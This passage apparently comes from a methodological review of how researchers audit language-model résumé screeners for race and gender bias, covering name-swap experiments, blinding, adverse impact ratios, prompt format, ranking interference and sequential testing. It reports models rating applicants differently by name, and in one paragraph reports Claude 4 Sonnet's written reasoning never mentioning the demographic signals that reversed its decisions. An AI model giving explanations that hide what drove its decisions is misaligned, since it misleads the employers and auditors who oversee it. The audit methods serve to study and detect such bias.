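Gaebler and colleagues made eight synthetic versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. Each version had a new name with pronouns and a title to match. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random, and removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then read the job description, the résumé and the transcript, summarized the applicant's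 qualifications, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the district should hire the person. Each model had 6,408 applications to rate, based on those of 801 real people.

A null result from this design could mean that the models treat groups equally, or that they did not detect the signals. Gaebler and colleagues therefore ran a manipulation check by asking each model to state the applicant's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Most of the failures came from weaker models that refused to answer or wrote nonsense.

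The models rated women moderately higher than men. They generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones, though the Mistral models showed smaller differences. Gaebler and colleagues then retested one model, GPT-3.5, and found the same pattern when they reworded the prompt, left out the interview, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. In the supplement to the published version, which covers 11 models, they convert the rating gaps into differences in hiring rates. These differences are a few percentage points and are largest when the employer hires only the top-rated applicants.

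In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that the tilt comes from post-training, when developers adjust a model's behavior, partly to correct biases.

### What happens when the names are removed

An employer worried about these effects might hide the names. Gaebler and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 by removing names, pronouns, titles, colleges and other obvious signs of race and gender from the real applications. This barely changed the ratios between the selection rates of the applicants' actual race and gender groups.

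They also checked whether the blinded applications still revealed applicants' race and gender. They converted each application into an embedding and trained a simple classifier to predict both from it. The classifier did so quite accurately from the blinded text, and in the later supplement blinding made little difference to its accuracy. Some clues are hard to remove, such as past jobs, which can suggest a gender, and the dialect in an interview transcript, which can suggest a race.

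There are at least two explanations for the unchanged ratios. GPT-3.5 may have inferred race and gender from the remaining text and reacted to them, or the groups may have differed in experience or interview quality, which blinding does not remove. The classifier shows that the first explanation is possible, but not that it is correct. The effect of the names was also small, so removing them could not have changed the ratios much.

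*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models react to inferred race. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymized résumés saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). Several open models favored the applicants from Howard and Morehouse.

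A college also signals prestige and region, so Karvonen and Marks tested the racial explanation by changing the models' internal activations. Using a separate set of texts, they found the direction $u$ along which the activations differed between Black and White people. They then moved each activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ along that direction:

$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u \rangle - b\big)\, u.$$

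Applying this to race and gender together in the experiments shrank the gap between the colleges to a very low level. This suggests the models were using some of the same information they get from names. It does not prove that the information was purely racial, because a direction learned from names may also include whatever else those names suggest.

### Results from newer models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* applied the design of Kline and colleagues to fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026. It tested each model on 24,024 pairs of profiles, four for each of 6,006 real job postings. Each prompt contained one profile and the posting's company, job title, location and date, and the model answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen, at temperature 0.

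Only pairs in which the two profiles got different answers carry information about the gap. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the White name got a "yes" and $c$ is the number in which only the Black name did, the gap is $(b - c)/24{,}024$. McNemar's test checks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would explain:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}.$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, $b$ is 953 and $c$ is 443, so the gap is 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names. $\chi^2$ is about 186, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

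| Model | Release date given | Share answered "yes" | Only White name advanced | Only Black name advanced | Gap in points (positive favors White names) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 |
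| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

Of the thirteen models released after GPT-3.5-turbo, nine significantly favored Black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favored women, with the largest gap, 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku.

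The paper interprets this as a reversal between generations of models and suggests that changes in post-training caused it. But its evidence for the earlier generation comes from a single model. Gaebler and colleagues also tested a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and found that it gave slightly higher ratings to women and minority applicants. Either the version or the task must have changed the direction of the bias, but the two audits cannot show which.

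Names can influence individual decisions even when the overall gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two names in 2,803 pairs (about 12%), but the differences almost canceled out. Individual names may have had effects in both directions, or the answers may have varied at random. The audit treats answers at temperature 0 as deterministic, so it has no measure of noise to separate these explanations.

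The prompts in that audit also contained very little about the job. Karvonen and Marks found that adding context can create a gap that doesn't appear in a simpler test. They used real résumés from information technology workers and instructed the models in every prompt not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four open models showed racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points. When the prompt also gave a company's name, location and description of its culture, Mistral Small 24B favored Black applicants by 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included the description from Meta's careers page.

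Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Across the settings they tried, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points and consistently favored Black and female applicants. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description left the gaps about the same size.

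The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one setting, changing the demographic signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and none of its reasoning for those decisions mentioned race or gender. An employer who reads a screening model's explanations could therefore miss an effect that a name swap detects.

Newer models may behave differently. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, found small effects in some hiring tests, where names that suggested White men received the lowest scores. However, both studies used short synthetic profiles rather than the realistic setting in which Karvonen and Marks found large gaps.

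### Why the audits disagree about direction

Some audits find bias against minority applicants. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites one in which models gave the least favorable advice about people with names associated with Black women. It cites another, with more than 750,000 prompts, in which hiring and salary recommendations favored names associated with White women. These studies tested a different question from an audit of a résumé screener and used different models, so a preference in salary advice may not carry over to a decision about whom to interview.

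The wording of the job advertisement can also change the direction of the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that models favored non-White candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language and penalized them when it used culturally coded language about fitting in. An audit that averages over both kinds of advertisement could miss both effects. The question format, such as rating one applicant or ranking several, may also matter.

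Because of these differences, the direction of the effect in one audit does not reliably predict its direction in another employer's screener. The auditor should therefore include that employer's own job advertisements in the test.

### What a name signals besides race and gender

Even when only the name changes, the model may infer several things from it. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, S. Michael Gaddis (2017) asked people which race they associated with various names. They were less likely to identify names such as Jalen and Nia as Black, which highly educated Black mothers tend to choose, than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha, which are more often chosen by less educated Black mothers. A researcher who picks the names that most clearly signal race may therefore also pick names that signal a lower social class.

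Names can suggest an age too. The names Bertrand and Mullainathan used were distinctive among people born in the late 1970s, who are now around 50, and later audits have reused the list. Unless the résumé gives an age, a model may infer that an entry-level applicant with one of these names is older than intended. A name may also be rare, hard to pronounce or suggestive of a foreign birthplace.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the condition that a swap must meet to isolate one of these signals. If $W$ stands for everything the reader infers about the applicant other than race, the condition is

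$$\Pr(W = w \mid \text{Black name}) = \Pr(W = w \mid \text{White name}) \quad \text{for every } w.$$

A name swap violates information equivalence if it changes the reader's beliefs about another trait, such as class. Suppose a screener ignores race but subtracts 4 points from any applicant it infers is from a poorer background. If it makes that inference for 56% of the Black names and none of the White ones, Black names score $0.56 \times 4 = 2.24$ points lower on average. The name does affect the score, but through an inference about class.

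Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their audit. The volunteers identified the intended race every time. They also read Black names as lower in status in 56% of ratings, compared with 0% for White names, and took people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings. Black names seemed less familiar but slightly easier to pronounce. Morla and colleagues conclude that any gap they find is a response to all of these signals together, and they do not interpret results for Hispanic names as effects of race at all.

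Employers may have paid little attention to what names signal besides race and gender. Kline and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that all first names within the same race and gender group had the same effect. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relation between callbacks and the average education of mothers who had chosen each name. Gaebler and colleagues tested language models and also found that particular names had only small effects beyond those of the groups they signaled. But comparing Black names with each other misses any class signal they all share, so these checks do not rule out class as an explanation for the gap between Black and White names.

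An auditor can test what a model infers from a name by asking it. Morla and colleagues gave four models each name on its own and asked about race, gender, social status and familiarity. All four identified race perfectly, but one classified 93% of the Black names as lower in status and another classified none of them that way. The auditor therefore has to run this check on the same model that screens the applicants.

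Asking about the name with a résumé attached is better, because a degree or job title could change what the model infers. The auditor could show the screener each version of a résumé in a separate call and ask for the applicant's likely age, country of birth and parents' education. If the answers differ between the Black and White names, the auditor can choose better-matched names or add the missing details to the résumé. In experiments with people, Dafoe and colleagues found that adding details helped with those details and closely related ones but not with others, and that telling respondents not to make assumptions didn't work.

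The model's answers show what it can infer from a name, but not whether it used that inference in the decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes this distinction for models that associate certain surnames with elite universities. An auditor could test whether class affects the decision by comparing the model's decisions on résumés that are identical except for names that suggest the same race but different classes, such as Jalen and DaShawn.

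Whether an audit needs information equivalence depends on its purpose. Kline and colleagues set out to measure disparate treatment "however motivated", and they argue that courts would probably see an employer's claim to be acting on differences in productivity as a pretext. An auditor can find out whether a screener disadvantages people with distinctively Black names without information equivalence, but needs it to explain the disadvantage or to predict what would happen if applicants stated their race directly.

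### Unequal uncertainty about applicants

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a different objection to these experiments in the early 1990s. Employers care about qualities an application doesn't show, and they may be less sure of those qualities in one group than in another. An experiment can then find a gap even if employers believe the groups are equally good on average.

Suppose an employer interviews an applicant if $q + \varepsilon > t$, where $q$ is the quality visible in the résumé, $\varepsilon$ is the employer's impression of everything else, and $t$ is the cutoff. For group $k$, let $\varepsilon$ have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The chance of an interview is

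$$\Pr(\text{interview}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{t - q}{\sigma_k}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Let $\sigma_k$ be 1 for one group and 2 for the other. If the résumés in the experiment fall 1 unit below the cutoff, the employer interviews 16% of the first group and 31% of the second. If they are 1 unit above it, the figures are 84% and 69%. The same employer appears to discriminate in opposite directions depending on how strong the researcher made the résumés.

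The objection applies to a model that answers only "yes" or "no", because the model may in effect be comparing applicants with a cutoff. It is much weaker when the auditor can see a score. If the score is the model's estimate of average quality, greater uncertainty about one group doesn't change that group's average score, so it can't explain a gap in average scores. But the problem can return if the scale has a maximum. On a scale that stops at 100, for example, an excellent applicant cannot score higher for possibly being even better. The problem also returns if an employer interviews only applicants above some score.

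In 2012, the economist David Neumark proposed a statistical correction that uses variation in résumé quality. An auditor of a language model can go further by repeating the name swap on résumés ranging from very weak to very strong. A gap that changes direction as quality rises would fit Heckman and Siegelman's account, while a gap that always favors the same group would be harder to explain by unequal uncertainty alone.

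Even if uncertainty explains the gap, the name still changed the decision. An applicant has a reasonable complaint if she loses an interview because the model's predictions are less certain for people with her name. This explanation is a bigger problem for claims about how the screener treats applicants in general, because the researcher's choice of résumés could have determined the result.

### Whether race or sex can be changed on its own

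The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), objects to the idea behind name-swap experiments. Defining a causal effect of race seems to require imagining the same person with a different race and everything else unchanged. She argues that race is not a separate trait that one can switch this way, because it consists partly of the social meanings and relations that the experiments try to hold fixed.

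Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to sex in machine learning in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Causal models treat sex as a cause that an analyst can change while leaving the other parts of the model unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many supposed effects of sex are part of what makes it a social category. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) cites a related argument by Drage and Mackereth against vendors who say they have removed race and gender from their hiring tools.

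In their audit, Gaebler and colleagues replaced every applicant's college with one of three large, diverse universities so that a historically Black college would not contradict a White name. This made the comparison cleaner, but the experiment could not detect a penalty for graduates of historically Black colleges. The data cannot settle whether to treat such a college as a separate qualification or as part of what it means for the applicant to be Black.

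*Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) treats race as a combination of elements such as names, dialect, skin color and neighborhood. Researchers can't assign someone a race, but they can change one element and measure how a decision maker responds. They can also compare people of the same race who differ in one element.

On this view, a name-swap audit estimates the effect of showing the screener one name instead of another. That effect is well defined whatever race turns out to be, and the auditor can make the change. Morla and colleagues describe their own audit this way, as a change to a surface signal of perceived race and gender. However, this approach supports a narrower conclusion. An audit that finds no effect of names does not show whether the screener responds to dialect or colleges, and adding up the results of separate tests of each element would miss effects that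 appear only when several occur together. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection also still applies to deciding which elements an employer may legitimately reward, which requires a moral or legal argument.

### The effect of a name and the adverse impact ratio

Hiring law often asks about selection rates instead of counterfactuals. The adverse impact ratio for group $k$ is

$$\text{AIR}_k = \frac{s_k}{\max_j s_j},$$

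where $s_k$ is the share of applicants from group $k$ that the employer selects and the denominator is the selection rate of the most selected group. Under the "four-fifths" rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio of 80% or lower is a warning sign.

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate these ratios and to make the results public. Gaebler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law does not require employers to act if an audit finds a disparity, and that it lets them decide whether it covers them. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, but companies still face private lawsuits. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the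 software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high risk and requires conformity assessments and monitoring.

The ratio and the name swap can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose 40% of an employer's White applicants and 60% of its Black applicants have a required certificate. Screener A ignores names, while screener B lowers every Black applicant's chance of an interview by 10 percentage points.

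| | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants with the certificate | 80% | 80% |
| Black applicants with the certificate | 80% | 70% |
| White applicants without it | 20% | 30% |
| Black applicants without it | 20% | 20% |
| All White applicants | 44% | 50% |
| All Black applicants | 56% | 50% |
| Effect of a Black name | 0 points | −10 points |
| Lowest adverse impact ratio | 0.79 | 1.00 |

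Screener A passes the name-swap test but fails the four-fifths rule because more of the Black applicants have the certificate. Screener B penalizes every Black applicant, but its selection-rate ratio is 1 because the penalty exactly offsets their stronger qualifications. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would object to Screener A and miss the racial penalty in Screener B.

Real experiments show that the four-fifths rule can miss a causal effect. In the study by Kline and colleagues, contact rates of 23.0% and 25.1% give a ratio of 0.92, which is above the 0.8 threshold, so the pooled results would pass even though 23 of the companies discriminated. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, but its ratio of about 0.93 would also pass. Bertrand and Mullainathan's figures give a ratio of 0.67, which would fail. A gap of a few percentage points violates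 the rule only if few applicants succeed.

The ratio also depends on the employer's cutoff, the minimum rating needed for an interview. With the real teaching applications, almost all the models that Gaebler and colleagues tested could raise concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cutoff. Claude Instant gave no Black or Hispanic applicant a 5, so its ratio was zero when only applicants with that top rating were interviewed. Ratios at strict cutoffs can be imprecise because few applicants may reach them, and a vendor could choose whichever cutoff looks best. An audit should therefore report the ratio at the employer's actual cutoff, with a margin of error.

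A screener that can't distinguish qualified from unqualified applicants can still pass both tests, because a model that gives everyone nearly the same score will show no effect of names and an adverse impact ratio close to 1. Webster audited eight AI platforms and found that several of those that appeared relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. The auditor can check for this by giving the screener some résumés that clearly fit the job and others that clearly don't.

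## How the format of the test changes the result

After choosing the applications and the names, an auditor has to decide how to question the model. The auditor can present one application at a time or several, and can request a yes or no, a score, or a ranking. The auditor also chooses the scale, the wording of the instruction, the order of the candidates and the number of repeated calls. Audits with conflicting results on the direction of bias often differ in several of these choices at once, so comparing them cannot show which choice affects the result.

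*FairFund-Bench* varied the format but kept the models and source texts the same. When its 14 models rated appeals for financial help one at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White ones, and Hispanic and Asian claimants 0.06 and 0.05 points more. When the same models ranked several appeals side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below White ones and showed no clear effect for Black claimants. In a third task, the models divided $10,000 among appeals. When only the names differed, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also told different stories, equal splits nearly disappeared, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Some of that increase may be noise, because the average ignores the direction of each model's gap and so random variation raises it.

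These effects are small. The cause of the reversal between rating and ranking is also unclear from the benchmark, because its rating prompts always contained one appeal and its ranking prompts always contained several. The reversal could come from the kind of answer requested or from the presence of competing appeals.

### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. They used 12 base profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency triage, and presented every profile under 40 different names. They tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, and three closed ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model rated single profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked profiles in groups of four, with ties allowed.

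The ranking groups came in four kinds. The first showed one profile under four names associated with different races. The second showed one profile under four names associated with the same race, with only a hobby or a neighborhood changed. The third mixed profiles of different quality and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. The fourth was a placebo that mixed profiles in the same way but used names associated with a single race. Other arms reworded the instructions, collected the answers as software function calls, and reran the original aid appeals.

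Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the published reversal. Their one main test, chosen in advance, was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants differed between rating and ranking. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. That interval is wide enough to include a reversal of the published size, so this result alone does not rule one out.

They therefore also ran equivalence tests, which ask whether the data can rule out an effect of a stated size. The auditor declares a margin $m$ beforehand. If the estimate is $\hat\tau$ with standard error $SE$, the auditor concludes that the true effect is smaller than $m$ when the whole interval

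$$\hat\tau \pm 1.645 \times SE$$

lies between $-m$ and $m$. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from *FairFund-Bench*: 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking positions. They also reported the smallest effect each test had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Test of the gap between Black and White applicants | Smallest detectable effect | Margin | Effect as large as the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | 0.064 points | 0.090 | Ruled out |
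| Ranking, hiring, first sample | 0.251 positions | 0.067 | Not ruled out |
| Ranking, hiring, enlarged sample | 0.074 positions | 0.067 | Ruled out |
| Ranking, lending | 0.132 positions | 0.067 | Not ruled out |
| Ranking, triage | 0.232 positions | 0.067 | Not ruled out |

The hiring results are the most informative, but part of the original finding could still hold. Black job applicants still got ratings 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half the published advantage, and the gap in lending was nearly the same. The ranking margin comes from a penalty for Asian claimants, but the test that used it concerned Black applicants. *FairFund-Bench* also made models rank the appeals in strict order, and allowing ties may have removed some of the effect. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran the original appeals through their own five models, both effects were in the published direction, but neither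 was distinguishable from zero.

Artificial disparities were planted in the triage data to check that the ranking test could find a real one. The test measured a planted gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and a planted gap of 0.25 as 0.19. It could not reliably distinguish planted gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero, and the disputed effects are about that size.

The models ranked the candidates as tied in every group of otherwise identical profiles, whether the names differed by race or the candidates differed only in a hobby. These ties are therefore not evidence about race specifically. All the usable ranking evidence came from groups that mixed different profiles.

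### Order and wording

In those mixed groups, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the same outcome was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Roy and colleagues found the opposite preference in other models, which were most likely to pick the strongest of four résumés when it came last.

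An auditor therefore cannot correct for order by subtracting a standard amount. Rotating the candidates so that each group appears equally often in each position keeps order from biasing comparisons between groups. But position can still affect the employer's real applicants, whose order might depend on when they applied, so an audit of a screener that ranks lists should report the position effect separately.

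Vohra and Ravikiran tested the effect of wording by giving the models two rewordings of the rating instruction. The test went wrong, and Black applicants now seemed to score far below White ones.

| Instruction | Mean rating, Black names | Mean rating, White names | Quality gap between the profiles shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 | 0.00 |
| First rewording | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.43 |
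| Second rewording | 3.05 | 3.48 | −0.44 |
| First rewording, names dealt again | 3.23 | 3.17 | 0.00 |
| Second rewording, names dealt again | 3.27 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

The schedule that matched names to profiles caused this apparent effect. This arm used only some of the possible combinations, and a numbering rule gave the Black names weaker profiles. Under the original instruction, the profiles that now carried Black names had received an average rating of 2.96, and those that now carried White names 3.39. The effect disappeared when Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings of the same profiles, and again when they assigned the names evenly and reran the test. Name swaps are supposed to prevent this confounding, but it returned when the researchers tested only a subset of the combinations. Researchers who run part of a full design should check that every group gets the same applications.

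Two rewordings in one domain are not enough to show that wording never matters. Gaebler and colleagues' results also held when the wording changed, but both studies tried only a few alternatives.

### Scores and yes-or-no answers

A yes-or-no answer can hide an effect that a score reveals. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5. Adding three preferred qualifications to the original résumé raised the average to 81.2. When asked for a yes-or-no answer, the same model shortlisted every version every time. Across all the models they tested, scores from 0 to 100 responded most to changes in qualifications, followed by scores from 1 to 5 and then yes-or-no answers.

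If the employer uses only the yes-or-no answer, the lower score did not harm this applicant. The same drop could still keep a weaker applicant from getting an interview. An auditor can use scores to find effects and then test the yes-or-no decision on borderline résumés, where a small change in score is most likely to change the decision.

### Why ranking breaks the no-interference assumption

In a ranking, candidates always interfere with each other, because one can move up only if another moves down. Suppose a model would give candidate A 80 points under a White name and 70 under a Black name, and that it then ranks A against two other candidates.

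| Scores of B and C | A's rank with the White name | A's rank with the Black name | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 75 and 60 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 75 and 72 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The same 10-point penalty lowers A by zero to two places, depending on the competition. In the middle row, B also rises from second to first, although nothing in B's application has changed. An auditor who measured the change in the gap between A and B would find a change of two places, twice A's own drop.

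"The effect of the name on A's rank" therefore has no single value. The effect for a given set of competitors and a given order is still well defined:

$$\tau(c, o) = E[R_A(\text{Black name}, c, o)] - E[R_A(\text{White name}, c, o)].$$

Here $R_A$ is A's rank, $c$ is the other applications in the prompt, including their names, and $o$ is the order. The auditor can change A's name while keeping $c$ and $o$ fixed, then average over the competitors and orders that the employer's system would produce. This average remains valid under interference, but it measures only relative treatment. If all three candidates had Black names and lost 10 points each, their ranks would stay the same.

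Experiments on employers have a similar problem. If a researcher sends each job two applications with Black names and two with White names, a Black applicant competes with one other Black applicant, while a White applicant competes with two. Phillips (2019), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?*, represents the employer's response as

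$$Y = \alpha + \beta T + \delta \beta N + \varepsilon,$$

where $T$ is 1 for a Black name, $N$ is the number of other applicants with Black names, and $\delta$ is the strength of the spillover. The measured gap is then $\beta + \delta\beta(1 - 2) = \beta(1 - \delta)$ instead of $\beta$. Using data from several earlier experiments, Phillips found that stronger competitors raised an applicant's chances, which makes $\delta$ positive and the measured gap too small. One possible reason is that employers judge an uncertain applicant partly by the rest of the pool. Under one set of assumptions, correcting for this raised measured discrimination by 30% on average.

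Phillips recommends sending one application per job or assigning each applicant's name independently of the others. For a model, the equivalent of one application per job is scoring each résumé in its own call, as Chen and Xiao did. But if the employer's system puts several résumés in one prompt, separate calls would test a different system. The auditor then has to put several résumés in each prompt and draw each candidate's name independently, so that Black and White candidates face the same mix of competitors on average.

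### Whether a small test predicts a larger one

A deployed model may also read far more than an auditor's short prompt, such as dozens of documents that a search system has selected and ranked. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) tested whether five documents are enough to predict the effect of 45 different ones. The documents were synthetic posts for or against remote work. After reading them, a model made six workplace decisions, each with office-centered (0), hybrid (1) and remote-centered (2) options. The effect is the average decision after pro-office posts minus the average after pro-remote posts, so a negative number means the model's decisions moved toward the position in the posts.

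Usman fixed the procedure in advance, then tried it on three new model families, which gave 18 combinations of model and decision. The short test ranked them well, with a correlation of 0.855 between the effects of five documents and those of 45. Its average error was 0.167, compared with 0.436 for predicting no effect. The rule flagged any combination with a short-test effect of at least 0.20 in either direction. It flagged nine, and all nine had an effect at least that large with 45 documents, although the short test got the direction of one wrong. The rule missed four others.

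| Model and decision | Effect of 5 documents | Effect of 45 documents | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5, exceptions to the office rule | 0.05 | 0.20 | Missed |
| Apertus, where to hire | −0.15 | −0.30 | Missed |
| Apertus, how to judge performance | 0.05 | 0.35 | Missed |
| Apertus, how to organize teams | −0.05 | −0.35 | Missed |
| LFM2.5, investment in offices | 0.20 | −0.30 | Wrong direction |

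Three of the four misses came from one model. A short test can help an auditor decide which models to examine first, but a small effect on that test is not enough reason to skip a model. Its results may also not carry over to another format. When Usman presented the 45 documents as a single file instead of a feed that the model scrolled through, the short test's prediction was no longer statistically significant. All of this evidence concerns remote work, so an auditor of a résumé screener would need to repeat the comparison with job applications.

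### Counting independent observations

A sound analysis starts by comparing versions of the same base application. For each application $i$, the auditor computes $d_i$, the average decision under Black names minus the average under White names. With $n$ unrelated applications, the estimated effect is the mean of the $d_i$, and its standard error is

$$SE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$. Statisticians call this clustering by base application. It counts each application once, however many names, wordings and repeated calls the auditor used on it.

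The smallest effect that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level is about 2.8 times the standard error. If the effect of a name varies between applications with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a test with 12 applications can reliably detect only an average effect of 12 points or more. Detecting an effect of 4 points takes about 110 applications. An audit that reports "no significant bias" should give the smallest effect it could reliably detect, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the screener is fair or the test was too weak to find the bias.

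The names and wordings used in a test are samples too. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models whether to invest in a startup and how much, and varied the founder's gender, origin and university. Each run made 5,400 calls but used only 36 names, six for each origin. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the advantage of French names over White American ones in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero. This change was significant when Facchini treated the calls as the sample ($p < 0.001$), but not when he treated the names as the sample ($p = 0.131$), after correcting for nine comparisons in both cases.

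Each of the six French names appeared in 150 calls. Another thousand calls would measure the response to those names more precisely, but would not show how the model responds to a seventh name or a different instruction. An auditor has to add names to support a claim about French names in general, and also add instructions if the claim is meant to hold across them.

### Stopping an audit early

Vohra and Ravikiran disclosed that they enlarged their hiring sample after the first result proved inconclusive. Ordinary significance tests do not account for this. Molitor and colleagues simulated an experiment with no real effect and checked the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. About 35% of the simulations produced a significant result at some point, although the test was designed for a 5% false positive rate.

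Anytime-valid inference fixes this by treating the test as a series of bets. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a screener penalizes Black names, and swaps the name once on each of a series of unrelated résumés. Only the pairs in which one version advances and the other doesn't are informative. If the name has no effect, each of these is equally likely to favor either version. The auditor starts with $1 and bets a fixed share $\lambda$ of the current total that the White name will win the next one:

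$$E_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1 + \lambda s_k),$$

where $s_k$ is $+1$ if the White name advanced and $-1$ if the Black name did. When the name has no effect, the bets are fair and the total doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, rely on the same property, which holds however often the auditor looks and whatever the reason for stopping.

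For a 5% error rate, the auditor can stop and report a penalty once the total reaches $20. If 28 of 40 informative pairs favor the White name, betting with $\lambda = 0.4$ brings the total to $1.4^{28} \times 0.6^{12}$, or about $27. An even split would leave about 3 cents. The auditor has to place each bet before seeing its result.

Repeated calls on one résumé are related observations, so they do not count as separate bets. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how well models read price charts, combines related observations into one score per independent block and bets on that score. In a hiring audit, each base application is one block.

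Stopping a test as soon as the result is significant also tends to exaggerate the size of the effect, because chance can inflate the estimate at that point. Molitor and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, continuing until the anytime-valid confidence interval is narrow enough. An auditor trying to show that an effect is negligible needs this kind of rule, because a test that stops only at significance might never stop.

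Anytime-valid intervals let an auditor check the results early and stop, but this flexibility makes them wider than ordinary intervals. In a study of attitudes toward asylum seekers with 18,021 respondents, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects and anytime-valid ones for 20. An ordinary test is more sensitive for an auditor who can afford all the planned calls and won't check the results early. Early stopping is more useful when each observation is expensive, for example because an expert has to grade it.

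### When the model changes

None of these intervals accounts for changes to the model after the test. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, two had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, and its pattern of nine effects had changed ($p = 0.005$, counting names). The extra investment it gave founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, though that change was not significant on its own. A repeat five weeks later gave 0.38. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, but the first run had not recorded which model the provider served, so Facchini cannot say what changed.

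When a model is replaced, a bias can shrink on one outcome and grow on another. DeepSeek's older model gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other funded founders, and its successor gave them about €9,000 more. But the gap between elite-university founders and others in the chance of getting any funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

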